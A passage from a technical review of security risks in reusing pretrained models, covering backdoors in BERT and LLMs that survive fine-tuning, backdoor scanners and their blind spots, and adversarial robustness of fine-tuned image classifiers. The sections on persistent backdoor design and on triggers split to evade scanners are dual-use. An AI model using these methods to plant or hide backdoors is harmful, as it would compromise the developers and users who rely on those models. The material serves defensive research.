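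It is not clear why full retraining left this attack almost intact but erased the latent backdoor. Neither team measured how far retraining moved the features. Perhaps a single exception is easier to preserve than a patch that has to work on every picture.

### Backdoors designed to survive full fine-tuning

Developers who reuse language models often retrain every weight. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) asked whether a backdoor in BERT would survive this retraining. Their triggers were rare letter strings such as "cf", meant to make the fine-tuned classifier label a negative review as positive, a toxic message as harmless or a spam email as legitimate.

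A formula from their paper helps to explain when fine-tuning erases a backdoor. Let g_b be the gradient of the backdoor's error, which is low when the trigger works, and g_c the gradient of the builder's ordinary training error. One training step of size η changes the backdoor's error by approximately

−η · (g_b · g_c)

Fine-tuning weakens the trigger if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, because their product is then negative and the backdoor's error rises. If they point in broadly the same direction, fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor even though the builder's data never contain the trigger. Kurita and colleagues prepared the weights to make opposing gradients less likely. Rare trigger words also help the attacker, because fine-tuning barely changes how the model represents words that hardly occur in the new data.

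The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label with the strongest attack method. The ranges cover attackers who had the builder's training data and attackers who had only a similar dataset.

| Task | Usual fine-tuning | Higher learning rate and smaller batches |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 50.0% to 63.1% |
| Toxic messages | 96.7% to 100% | 81.7% to 100% |
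| Spam | 57.8% to 60.5% | No result, because training failed |

The trigger words had little effect on untampered models, which gave the attacker's label at most 13.9% of the time. Tampering barely changed ordinary performance on the first two tasks. On spam, an attacker without the builder's data lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed spam and false alarms, from 99.0 to 68.8, and few builders would keep a model that performed so badly. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam was harder to attack because the emails contain strong and repeated signs of what they are.

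For sentiment, raising the learning rate weakened the trigger far more than shrinking the batch size. Raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced the trigger's success from 100% to 65.0%, while smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%. This agrees with the evidence from untouched models that larger training steps weaken inherited flaws. However, the trigger still worked at least half the time, and the two changes together lowered a clean classifier's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%.

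Triggers can also be meaningful words. In another test, the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia, caused the model to classify every negative review as positive after the usual fine-tuning, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92%. A company could in theory use such a model to improve its own ratings without anyone having to insert an odd string into the text.

Many backdoors fade when builders fine-tune a model repeatedly. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this on newer language models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The builder first fine-tuned on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted, then on tasks from other fields. Over several rounds, representative older attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while a backdoor the team designed to persist kept more than 99%.

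Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the backdoor's gradient aligns with the clean task's gradient. An ordinary backdoor scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. The persistent one scored 0.60 and stayed at 100%. The comparison supports their account, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even a score of 0.20 should strengthen a backdoor slightly under Kurita and colleagues' formula. However, that formula covers only one small step and uses gradients with respect to the weights, while Cui and colleagues measured gradients at the last layer's outputs.

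They also found that training methods meant to stop a model from forgetting its earlier skills can help preserve a backdoor. A builder who uses such a method to keep the source model's skills may therefore keep the backdoor too.

Another way to make a backdoor last is to put it where fine-tuning changes the model least. Ban and Dong targeted the early layers for the same reason in their attack on untampered models. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) applies this idea to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After clean fine-tuning, the planted behaviour appeared 95.3% and 91.7% of the time in two simulated environments, and 79.8% of the time on real robots. The rates for an earlier attack were 31.7%, 39.4% and 36.6%. Performance on ordinary tasks was 95.0%, compared with 96.4% for untampered models. These systems produce movements instead of labels, but the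 results show the same gap between backdoors designed to survive retraining and those that are not.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself activates a backdoor in a language model. Testing the model before fine-tuning would miss the behaviour, as with latent backdoors in classifiers.

### Detecting planted behaviour

A builder who suspects that a text classifier has been tampered with can insert each word of the vocabulary into sample texts and measure how often it changes the label. Kurita and colleagues did this and compared each word's effect with its frequency. The triggers they had planted stood out as rare words with very strong effects in the sentiment and toxicity classifiers, but less clearly in the spam classifier, where the attack itself was weaker. They expected the check to work less well on triggers made of several words,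 because the number of combinations grows quickly.

More recent scanners mostly target generative language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack detected 36 of 41 tampered models, which each produced one fixed output when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a harder test, where the trigger made a model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

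Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would make no errors on 13 of them about a quarter of the time. On a large public repository where one model in 1,000 had been tampered with, even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for each tampered model.

Scanning is easier if it doesn't require finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off harmful responses. *TokenScanner* (2026) found the same in small add-ons for image generators, where most fragments of a trigger, and most words that the model represents similarly to the trigger, produced the planted behaviour.

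The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) doesn't find a working trigger for every backdoor. One test model repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious prompts, but none of them set off the behaviour, so an investigator would have a useful clue but no proof.

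An attacker can also train a model to ignore a partial trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on backdoors that respond only when one phrase appears in the operator's instructions and another appears in the user's message. A search that tries one phrase at a time would find nothing unusual.

Monitoring a model's internal activity while it runs may be easier than reconstructing a trigger in advance. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers knew the trigger, which a builder would not. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cites simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, that recognised when a backdoor was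 about to act. Some of them had no examples of the trigger in their training data. The classifiers were tested on models in which researchers had planted the backdoor, so the results don't show how well the method works against an attacker trying to evade it.

Scanners that look for a suspicious output can also miss latent backdoors in feature extractors, as Neural Cleanse did. Comparing features might work better, since pictures with the patch have almost the same features whatever else they show. The builder would still have to try a patch close enough to the real one to see the effect.

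## Measured comparisons of cost, accuracy and robustness

The attacks on untampered models show that a public checkpoint can help an attacker, but a model trained from scratch has weaknesses too. To test whether training from scratch would give a more robust classifier, researchers train classifiers for the same task in several ways and attack each one with full access to its weights. This measures how fragile the classifier itself is, regardless of how closely it resembles a public copy. The test is harsh on a model trained from scratch, because a real attacker would usually have none of its weights.

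### Training from scratch compared with reusing an ImageNet model

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, trained ResNet18 classifiers for seven tasks in three ways. They started from random weights, trained a new last layer on a frozen ImageNet model, or fine-tuned the whole ImageNet model. For one task, they made a dataset by shifting the 26 letters of the alphabet and adding noise, with 1,000 training images per letter. For each method, they tried several learning rates and reported the most accurate result. They then attacked the classifiers with ten steps of untargeted projected gradient descent.

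In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy on ordinary pictures and the second is robust accuracy.

| Task | From scratch | Last layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62% / 40.23% | 86.45% / 3.38% | 89.78% / 15.70% |
| Cars | 74.54% / 53.61% | 41.90% / 0.12% | 81.25% / 18.57% |
| Food | 74.52% / 28.24% | 58.59% / 0.74% | 78.93% / 22.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44% / 57.33% | 78.48% / 0.00% | 95.54% / 1.34% |
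| Letters | 100.00% / 99.92% | 59.60% / 0.00% | 99.94% / 2.90% |

On all seven tasks, the fully fine-tuned model had lower robust accuracy than the one trained from scratch, and the model with only a new last layer had the lowest. The fully fine-tuned model was also more accurate than the last-layer model on ordinary images in every task, so these results give a builder with enough compute for full fine-tuning no reason to train only the last layer.

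Zhang and colleagues used a very small perturbation budget, which they give as 0.5 under the L-infinity measure without stating the scale. This is almost certainly half a brightness step out of 255, because on a scale of 0 to 1 a change of 0.5 could turn any picture plain grey. With a budget of 2 steps, the same attack reduced the accuracy of the from-scratch models to 5.45% on pets and 1.14% on CIFAR-10. Many image studies allow 8 steps. Ordinary training therefore gave little protection at common budgets on these photographs, with or without a public model.

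At the same small budget, the team also ran AutoAttack, the combination of methods that Mamede and colleagues used on deepfake detectors. The next table compares robust accuracy under the two attacks.

| Task | From scratch, ten-step attack | From scratch, AutoAttack | Fine-tuned, ten-step attack | Fine-tuned, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 40.23% | 5.61% | 15.70% | 1.04% |
| Cars | 53.61% | 3.46% | 18.57% | 2.46% |
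| Food | 28.24% | 2.45% | 22.30% | 0.20% |
| Flowers | 55.96% | 3.48% | 27.86% | 11.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.33% | 18.61% | 1.34% | 0.41% |
| Letters | 99.92% | 99.69% | 2.90% | 0.00% |

Zhang and colleagues' figures contain two exceptions to their claim that the fine-tuned models did worse under every attack they tried. On flowers, the fine-tuned model was almost 8 points more robust under AutoAttack. On food, it was slightly more robust under the single-step fast gradient sign method with a budget of 2, at 4.97% against 4.29%.

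How much the gaps shrink matters more than the exceptions. Under a stronger attack, the advantage of training from scratch falls from 24.5 points to 4.6 on pets and from 35 to 1 on cars. Most of the from-scratch models' apparent robustness on these two tasks came from a weak attack that missed changes the stronger one could find. The gap is still 18 points on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and nearly 100 on letters.

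On CIFAR-10 and the letters, the from-scratch models were already at least 95% accurate. Starting from ImageNet weights barely improved accuracy on those two tasks and made the models noticeably less robust. On the other five tasks, full fine-tuning raised ordinary accuracy by between 4 and 31 points, and the from-scratch models had little robustness to lose once the attack was strong enough. The case against reusing public weights is therefore clearest when the builder has enough data to train an accurate model from scratch.

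### Evidence that the weakness came from the source model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned classifiers inherit their vulnerability from the ImageNet model, since a lower score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model was the cause. They computed a single universal perturbation using only the ImageNet model and added it to pictures from the new tasks. The fine-tuned classifiers lost much of their accuracy, while classifiers trained from scratch were hardly affected. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers.

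This is good evidence that the two related models share specific weaknesses, and it agrees with Ban and Dong's attacks on fully fine-tuned models. But it can't separate the effect of copied weights from that of shared training data, because the from-scratch classifiers had neither the ImageNet weights nor any training on ImageNet pictures. A useful control would be a classifier fine-tuned from another ImageNet model that was trained separately from different random weights. If the pattern fooled that classifier equally well, similar data would be enough to explain the result.

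The team also tested when the weaknesses appeared. They made a universal pattern for the finished fine-tuned model on the letters task, then tried it on versions saved earlier in training. It already worked very well on the earliest versions, which had seen few letters, so the weaknesses are unlikely to have come from the new data.

The pattern that fooled the fine-tuned letter classifier looked like noise to a person, but the classifier identified it as the letter A with 100% confidence even without a picture underneath. The pattern needed to fool the classifier trained from scratch contained visible edges of the letter it imitated, which a person might notice.

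Zhang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet features are poorly suited to letters. They measured how far an attack could move each model's features relative to the largest change in any pixel. On pictures of letters, this ratio averaged 367.4 for an ImageNet model and 32.9 for a model trained on letters. The elevenfold difference fits their explanation but doesn't directly measure risk, because two networks can produce features on different scales and at different distances from a class boundary.

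Across the seven tasks, robustness generally fell further the more the new pictures differed from ImageNet, as measured by the source model's features. This result concerns attackers with full access to the retrained model, who can exploit its features even if they have changed a lot. It is compatible with the theory that attacks computed on a public copy work best when the tasks are similar, because that theory concerns attackers who have only the public copy and need the features to stay much the same.

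The choice of source model also affected the results. Zhang and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks, from ResNet18 at 42.7 MB to a wide 101-layer network at 477 MB. Averaged over the seven tasks, accuracy after full fine-tuning rose from 90.24% for the smallest to 93.01% for the largest, and robust accuracy rose from 16.71% to 29.64%. The robust accuracy figures come from the ten-step attack, so some of the gain in robustness could disappear under AutoAttack.

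In another comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the more accurate model was less robust. They trained two source models, each on 50,000 images in ten classes, one using ImageNet animals and the other CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned both to classify pets. The ImageNet version reached 75.91% accuracy and 17.03% robust accuracy, against 62.85% and 26.49% for the CIFAR-10 version. They think the harder ImageNet task encouraged the network to use more non-robust features. The two datasets also differ in image resolution, which could affect both measures.

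### How robustness changes during fine-tuning

Measuring only the finished model can miss a better version from earlier in training. Li and colleagues followed 231 models through fine-tuning, checking them as often as every 50 training steps at the start. All began from the same vision transformer, pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures. They tested attacks on five new tasks, using projected gradient descent with 15 iterations and changing pixel values by at most 1 brightness step.

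On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects in 256 classes, robust accuracy with several methods rose to about 25% near step 400 but had fallen to about 10% by the end. Ordinary accuracy kept rising and reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. The team's explanation is that the model first learns to use the source model's features for the new task, which improves accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures. Later it gains its last few points of ordinary accuracy from non-robust features.

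Robustness fell most steeply on Caltech-256 and on two tasks that require fine distinctions, telling apart 200 bird species and 120 dog breeds, as the models gained roughly their last ten points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robustness stayed fairly stable over the last two points of accuracy. Stopping training early could preserve more robustness but would reduce accuracy somewhat. Even at the 25% peak in robustness on Caltech-256, a very small attack caused the model to misclassify three quarters of pictures.

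Li and colleagues compared seven methods. LoRA, full fine-tuning and training only the last layer are familiar from the earlier experiments. The others are:

- BitFit, which trains only the constants that layers add to their results.
- Adapter, which inserts small trainable layers into the network.
- Compacter, which does the same with fewer numbers by building the weights of the new layers from smaller matrices.
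- IA³, which multiplies some of the network's internal outputs by trained factors.

The researchers scored each method by plotting ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy for every version of the model saved during training. They kept the versions that no other version beat on both measures and calculated the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means the method offers better combinations of ordinary and robust accuracy.

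| Method | Share of weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapter | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
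| Last layer only | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit is best for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. BitFit clearly leads on the two CIFAR tasks, but Compacter beats it by only 0.01 on the other three, and the team rounded scores to two decimal places and gave no margins of error. BitFit is close to the best method on all five tasks, so a builder who doesn't know how hard the task is could reasonably start there. The paper's text also attaches some percentages to the wrong datasets. BitFit's score is 81.5% above average on CIFAR-10 and 75% above on CIFAR-100, not the reverse, and Compacter's is 24% above average on Caltech-256 and 57.5% above on dogs.

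The number of trained weights is a poor guide to these scores. Compacter and IA³ train the same share of the weights, but their scores differ by 0.04 on dogs. Adapter trains the most weights of any lightweight method and has the lowest score on Caltech-256 and birds. Full fine-tuning scored higher than last-layer training on all five tasks. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results, although the network and attack were different. Li and colleagues trained no models from scratch, so their results can help a builder choose between ways of reusing a model but can't show how reuse compares with training from scratch.

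In a separate test of robustness to natural changes, the team fine-tuned models on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as sketches or clip art. Accuracy on the new styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, whereas accuracy under attack fell steeply. Full fine-tuning did best, at 73%, and training only the last layer did worst, at 61%.

Fine-tuning can still badly reduce natural robustness if the learning rate is too high. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports the worst losses in models pretrained on the largest datasets, including one trained on two billion images. With a low learning rate, that model's score on the paper's robustness index improved from −38.1 to −4.8, though it remained among the weakest. These tests help predict performance in unfamiliar conditions,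 but a good result doesn't mean that a model resists deliberate attacks.

### Comparing public checkpoints, and text models

A builder who freezes the public layers can still choose which checkpoint to take them from. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared eight public ResNet50 checkpoints of the same size, all trained on ImageNet, one with labels and seven with self-supervised methods. The researchers added new final layers to each for a range of image tasks, then attacked the resulting models with both changes made for each image and universal patterns.

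A builder who picked the checkpoint with the highest ImageNet accuracy would have chosen the least robust of the eight on the new tasks. That checkpoint, trained with labels, scored 76.1% on ImageNet, but on the new tasks it averaged 74.6% on ordinary pictures and 31.2% under attack. MoCoV3, a self-supervised checkpoint, scored 74.6% on ImageNet but averaged 80.5% on ordinary pictures and 40.3% under attack on the new tasks.

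The better checkpoint costs the builder nothing extra, since both are free to download and take the same computing power to run. But its advantage became much smaller after full fine-tuning, and all eight checkpoints were about equally vulnerable when the team used them to find objects or label every pixel. The robust accuracies are also much higher than those Zhang and colleagues measured with a frozen network, but that doesn't mean these checkpoints are safer, because the average includes universal patterns, which tend to be weaker than changes made for a single picture. All eight had ordinary training, unlike the adversarially trained source models that some publishers offer.

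The evidence for text models is more limited. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compares ten public models with versions that developers had fine-tuned from them, using six attacks on four datasets. Eight of the ten were less robust after fine-tuning, by 16.84% on average. All eight used the BERT design, while the two that became more robust used Electra. Two models are too few to recommend Electra on security grounds. The comparison is also with the source models rather than with classifiers trained from scratch.

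### What the cheaper methods save

People usually train fewer weights to save time and memory. Two recent studies measured this on image classifiers. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) gives total training times for CLIP on a scene-recognition task with 16 labelled pictures per class. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025) trained VMamba-B, an ImageNet model with about 88 million weights, to recognise 47 kinds of texture on a single A100 graphics processor.

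| Method | CLIP, total time | VMamba-B, time per epoch | VMamba-B, peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 2 minutes | 36.1 seconds | 11.2 GB |
| LoRA | 19 minutes | 45.0 seconds | 67.5 GB |
| Full fine-tuning | 20 to 21 minutes | 49.2 seconds | 72.3 GB |

LoRA trained only 740,911 weights of VMamba-B, fewer than 1% of the number trained in full fine-tuning, but it used 93% as much memory and took 91% as long. On CLIP, BitFit and LoRA also took almost as long as full fine-tuning. This is because most of the work lies in passing images forward through the network and gradients back through it, and training weights deep inside the network requires both, however few those weights are. Training only a separate last layer avoids the backward pass through the rest of the network.

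The same reasoning applies to memory. VMamba-B's weights, their gradients and the two extra numbers that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps for each weight would take up about 1.4 GB at four bytes per number. Most of the 72.3 GB must therefore hold the intermediate results needed for the backward pass, and LoRA needs nearly all of these too. Hergenröther and Orvieto caution that their LoRA code for this network was probably not well optimised.

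*Beyond LoRA* (2026) reports that training a sparse selection of weights used 31% to 33% less peak memory than LoRA for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) found that on an A100, with small batches of text, LoRA sometimes took longer per step than full fine-tuning because its added matrices require extra computation. LoRA saves storage more reliably, since a builder with many tasks can keep one copy of the public model and a small file for each task.

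The large saving comes from leaving the public layers entirely unchanged. This was also the least robust option in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and it means the model computes exactly the same features as the attacker's copy. Among methods that need the backward pass, full fine-tuning uses only about a tenth more resources than LoRA in these measurements, so the choice between them can depend on accuracy and robustness. LoRA scored better on four of Li and colleagues' five tasks. Hergenröther and Orvieto found it more accurate on ordinary pictures in five of the six networks they tried.

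### When the safer method doesn't work

Builders are sometimes limited by training data rather than computing power. When Wang and colleagues had only 50 pictures per person, retraining two more layers of the face classifier cut its accuracy to 19.1%. The extra retraining should have made feature matching harder, but robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so it would have been at most 19.1%. The team gave this loss of accuracy and the lower training cost as two reasons why many frameworks trained only the last layer by default.

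More recent results suggest that small datasets are less of an obstacle to full fine-tuning than they were in 2018. On the texture task, which also has limited training data, Hergenröther and Orvieto found that full fine-tuning was more accurate than last-layer training in all six networks, by 2 to 6 points. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* attributes failures with very few images to Adam and reports success with plain gradient descent, which took about the same time. Neither study tested its models against attacks. If a training method works with scarce data because it keeps the weights close to their public values, it may also leave the model open to attacks computed on the public copy.

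The builder must also weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against robustness to attack. Suppose attackers alter a share q of all the pictures that a classifier receives. Its overall accuracy is then

(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × robust accuracy

For pets, the from-scratch model beats the fully fine-tuned one only if more than 54% of pictures are attacked with the ten-step attack, or more than 86% with AutoAttack. Few services face attacks on that scale, so a builder who counts every mistake equally is better off reusing the public model. For CIFAR-10 the thresholds are 0.2% and 0.5%, because the two models are almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures.

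Mistakes are rarely equally harmful, though. Letting an intruder through a door can do far more harm than turning an employee away once, and the thresholds fall as the harm from a successful attack rises. The figures also assume that attackers have full access to both models. With only public information, an attacker is much more likely to have a close copy of the fine-tuned model than of the other, which would lower the thresholds further.

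## Whether robustness is inherited too: experiments with adversarial training

The source models in those comparisons were all trained in the ordinary way. If a derived model inherits fragile features from an ordinary source model, it might inherit more robust ones from a source model that the publisher had hardened against attacks. One publisher's hardening would then benefit everyone who downloaded the checkpoint.

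### How adversarial training works and what it costs

Adversarial training hardens a model by training it on attacked inputs. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, write it for a derived model as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ̂ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ, θ̂) ]

Here y is the label of picture x, and δ and ε are again the change and its budget. The builder trains the weights θ̂ and leaves the weights θ frozen. The inner problem is to find the change within the budget that does the most damage. The outer problem is to adjust θ̂ so that even this change does little damage.

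Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. They have to repeat the attack for every batch of images, because each update to the weights changes which perturbations fool the model.

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step, so training with k attack steps takes roughly k + 1 times as long. This is consistent with *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, in which Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained against a ten-step attack and reported that it took at least ten times as long as usual. Free adversarial training reduces this time by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack.

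Adversarial training also removes the main computational benefit of freezing layers, because computing the attack requires passing gradients back through the whole network to the pixels, even if the builder changes none of the weights in between. Robustness also suffers when the training dataset is small. Both problems are reasons to do adversarial training once, on the source model.

### Robust layers that stay frozen

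Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, investigated which part of a network makes it robust. They took adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the last few of their 17 blocks of layers, and retrained those blocks on ordinary images from the same dataset. Robust accuracy was maintained or rose slightly when they retrained only the final blocks, but dropped suddenly when they retrained more. They concluded that an adversarially trained network owes its robustness mainly to its feature extractor.

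They then tried new tasks by adversarially training a ResNet50 on ImageNet, freezing it, and training new last layers on ordinary CIFAR pictures. The table compares the results with those from an ordinary ImageNet model, under a 20-step attack with a budget of 5 brightness steps.

| New task | Source model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
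| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust | 68.88% | 15.21% |

The builder loses 2 to 4 points of ordinary accuracy and gains some robustness without running any attacks during training. When the team adversarially trained networks of the same design directly on the CIFAR images, the networks reached 53.11% and 29.54% robust accuracy, so the inherited robust accuracy was roughly half as high.

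Adding more new layers on top of an ordinary source model also seemed to help. With five extra layers, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from zero to 6.61%. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the extra layers were only depriving the attack of usable gradients, so they tried the Carlini and Wagner attack, which is less prone to this problem. Robust accuracy fell back to zero under that attack, while models built on the robust source kept their robustness.

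However, freezing robust layers doesn't guarantee a robust classifier. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining only the last layer of an adversarially trained model on unperturbed images can noticeably raise its accuracy on such images but lower its robustness by even more. Some features from a robust extractor are easier to disturb than others, and the new last layer may depend on them. The bound by Nern and colleagues is consistent with this, since it limits the damage only when the last layer's weights are modest.

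It is less clear whether a robust source model lowers the builder's accuracy. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and ordinary ImageNet models on 12 datasets. Hua and colleagues cite the study as evidence that adversarial pretraining improves ordinary accuracy on new tasks, even though robust models are less accurate on ImageNet itself. The results of Shafahi and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a robust ResNet18 for seven tasks. It was less accurate than an ordinary source model on five of them, by 19 points on cars, and about equal on CIFAR-10 and letters. The size of the budget used in pretraining may explain some of the disagreement. A builder can't assume that a robust checkpoint will preserve accuracy, but can check by fine-tuning both kinds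 and comparing the results.

### What ordinary fine-tuning erases

Hua and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of training methods. They started from an ImageNet model that its publisher had adversarially trained with a budget of 4 brightness steps, and retrained it for new tasks with and without adversarial training. The table shows their results for Swin, a type of vision transformer, under a ten-step attack with a budget of 8. Each cell lists ordinary accuracy, then robust accuracy.

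| Weights trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Caltech-256, ordinary training | Caltech-256, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 90.33% / 21.91% | 84.16% / 37.30% | 85.01% / 47.10% | 81.79% / 54.47% |
| BitFit | 98.80% / 7.06% | 90.25% / 56.94% | 88.49% / 0.79% | 79.50% / 52.43% |
| LoRA | 98.49% / 13.51% | 90.02% / 56.88% | 87.24% / 1.49% | 77.02% / 50.25% |
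| All | 98.66% / 0.92% | 93.02% / 59.12% | 87.89% / 0.16% | 77.35% / 49.13% |

Ordinary full fine-tuning left almost none of the source model's robustness. BitFit and LoRA did little better on Caltech-256. An older vision transformer design kept somewhat more after full fine-tuning, 9.57% on CIFAR-10 and 6.41% on Caltech-256.

When the source model is robust, training only the last layer gives a more robust model than full fine-tuning, because changing the features can remove the robustness they carry over. This reverses the order found with an ordinary source model. On Caltech-256, ordinary training of just the last layer came within about 2 points of the robust accuracy of full adversarial fine-tuning, was nearly 8 points more accurate on ordinary pictures, and took far less computation.

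The robust accuracies in the table are somewhat too high. Under AutoAttack with the same budget, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.12% to 54.9% for full adversarial fine-tuning and from 37.30% to 26.6% for adversarial training of the last layer.

Zhang and colleagues obtained a much more encouraging result. After ordinary full fine-tuning, their robust source model still gave 75.44% robust accuracy on pets and 66.10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.70% and 1.34% for an ordinary source model. But they allowed changes of apparently half a brightness step, only a sixteenth of what Hua and colleagues allowed, and their ten-step attack had already overstated the robustness of their from-scratch models. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves some protection against very small changes and hardly any against changes of the size most image studies allow.

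Other kinds of robustness can disappear in the same way. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) studied noise, blur, snow and similar non-adversarial image corruptions. They compared an ordinary ResNet50 with versions trained on artificially corrupted images. When the networks were frozen and used for object detection, noise cut the ordinary network's performance by 36% and that of the best corruption-trained network by 16%. After full fine-tuning, the corruption-trained networks kept an advantage in object detection, but on CIFAR-10 the ordinary network handled corruption best. A Swin Transformer without corruption training beat them all at object detection. Yamada and Otani argue that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights but not robustness that comes from a network's design.

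A builder can try to slow the loss. Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned every layer while penalising any movement of the features, by minimising

loss(x, y) + λ · ‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖

where E₀ is the robust public extractor, E is the builder's retrained copy and λ sets the size of the penalty. The next table shows what happened when they moved a robust CIFAR-100 model to CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8.

| Penalty λ | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
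|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Layers frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With λ at 0.005, the model was as robust as one with frozen layers and 7 points more accurate. Compared with nearly unrestricted fine-tuning, its robust accuracy was 17 points higher, but its ordinary accuracy was about 10 points lower.

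### Adversarial training in both stages

Robust accuracy is highest when builders also train adversarially on the new task. Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a network on a low-resolution copy of ImageNet, then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR images. They tested it using a 20-step attack with a budget of 8.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
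|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial in both stages | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy by about 10 points and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. When the team removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment on a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only about 1 point, so the gain did not depend on the source model having seen similar pictures. Adversarially training only the last layer gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly more than adversarial training from scratch. Pretraining without adversarial examples gave no substantial robustness.

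Fine-tuning took the builder only 5 epochs, compared with 100 for training from scratch. If both used the same ten-step attack, the computation was equivalent to 55 ordinary epochs instead of 1,100.

Hua and colleagues found that when the builder trains adversarially, the choice of source model matters most for methods that update fewer parameters. With Swin on CIFAR-10, switching from an ordinary to a robust source raised robust accuracy from 51.79% to 59.12% for full fine-tuning, from 47.67% to 56.88% for LoRA, and from 1.62% to 37.30% for training the last layer alone. On Caltech-256, LoRA with an ordinary source failed to learn the task. A larger pretraining dataset did not make up for the lack of a robust source, since full adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP reached only 5.29% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, compared with 36.68% for a robust ImageNet model of the same kind.

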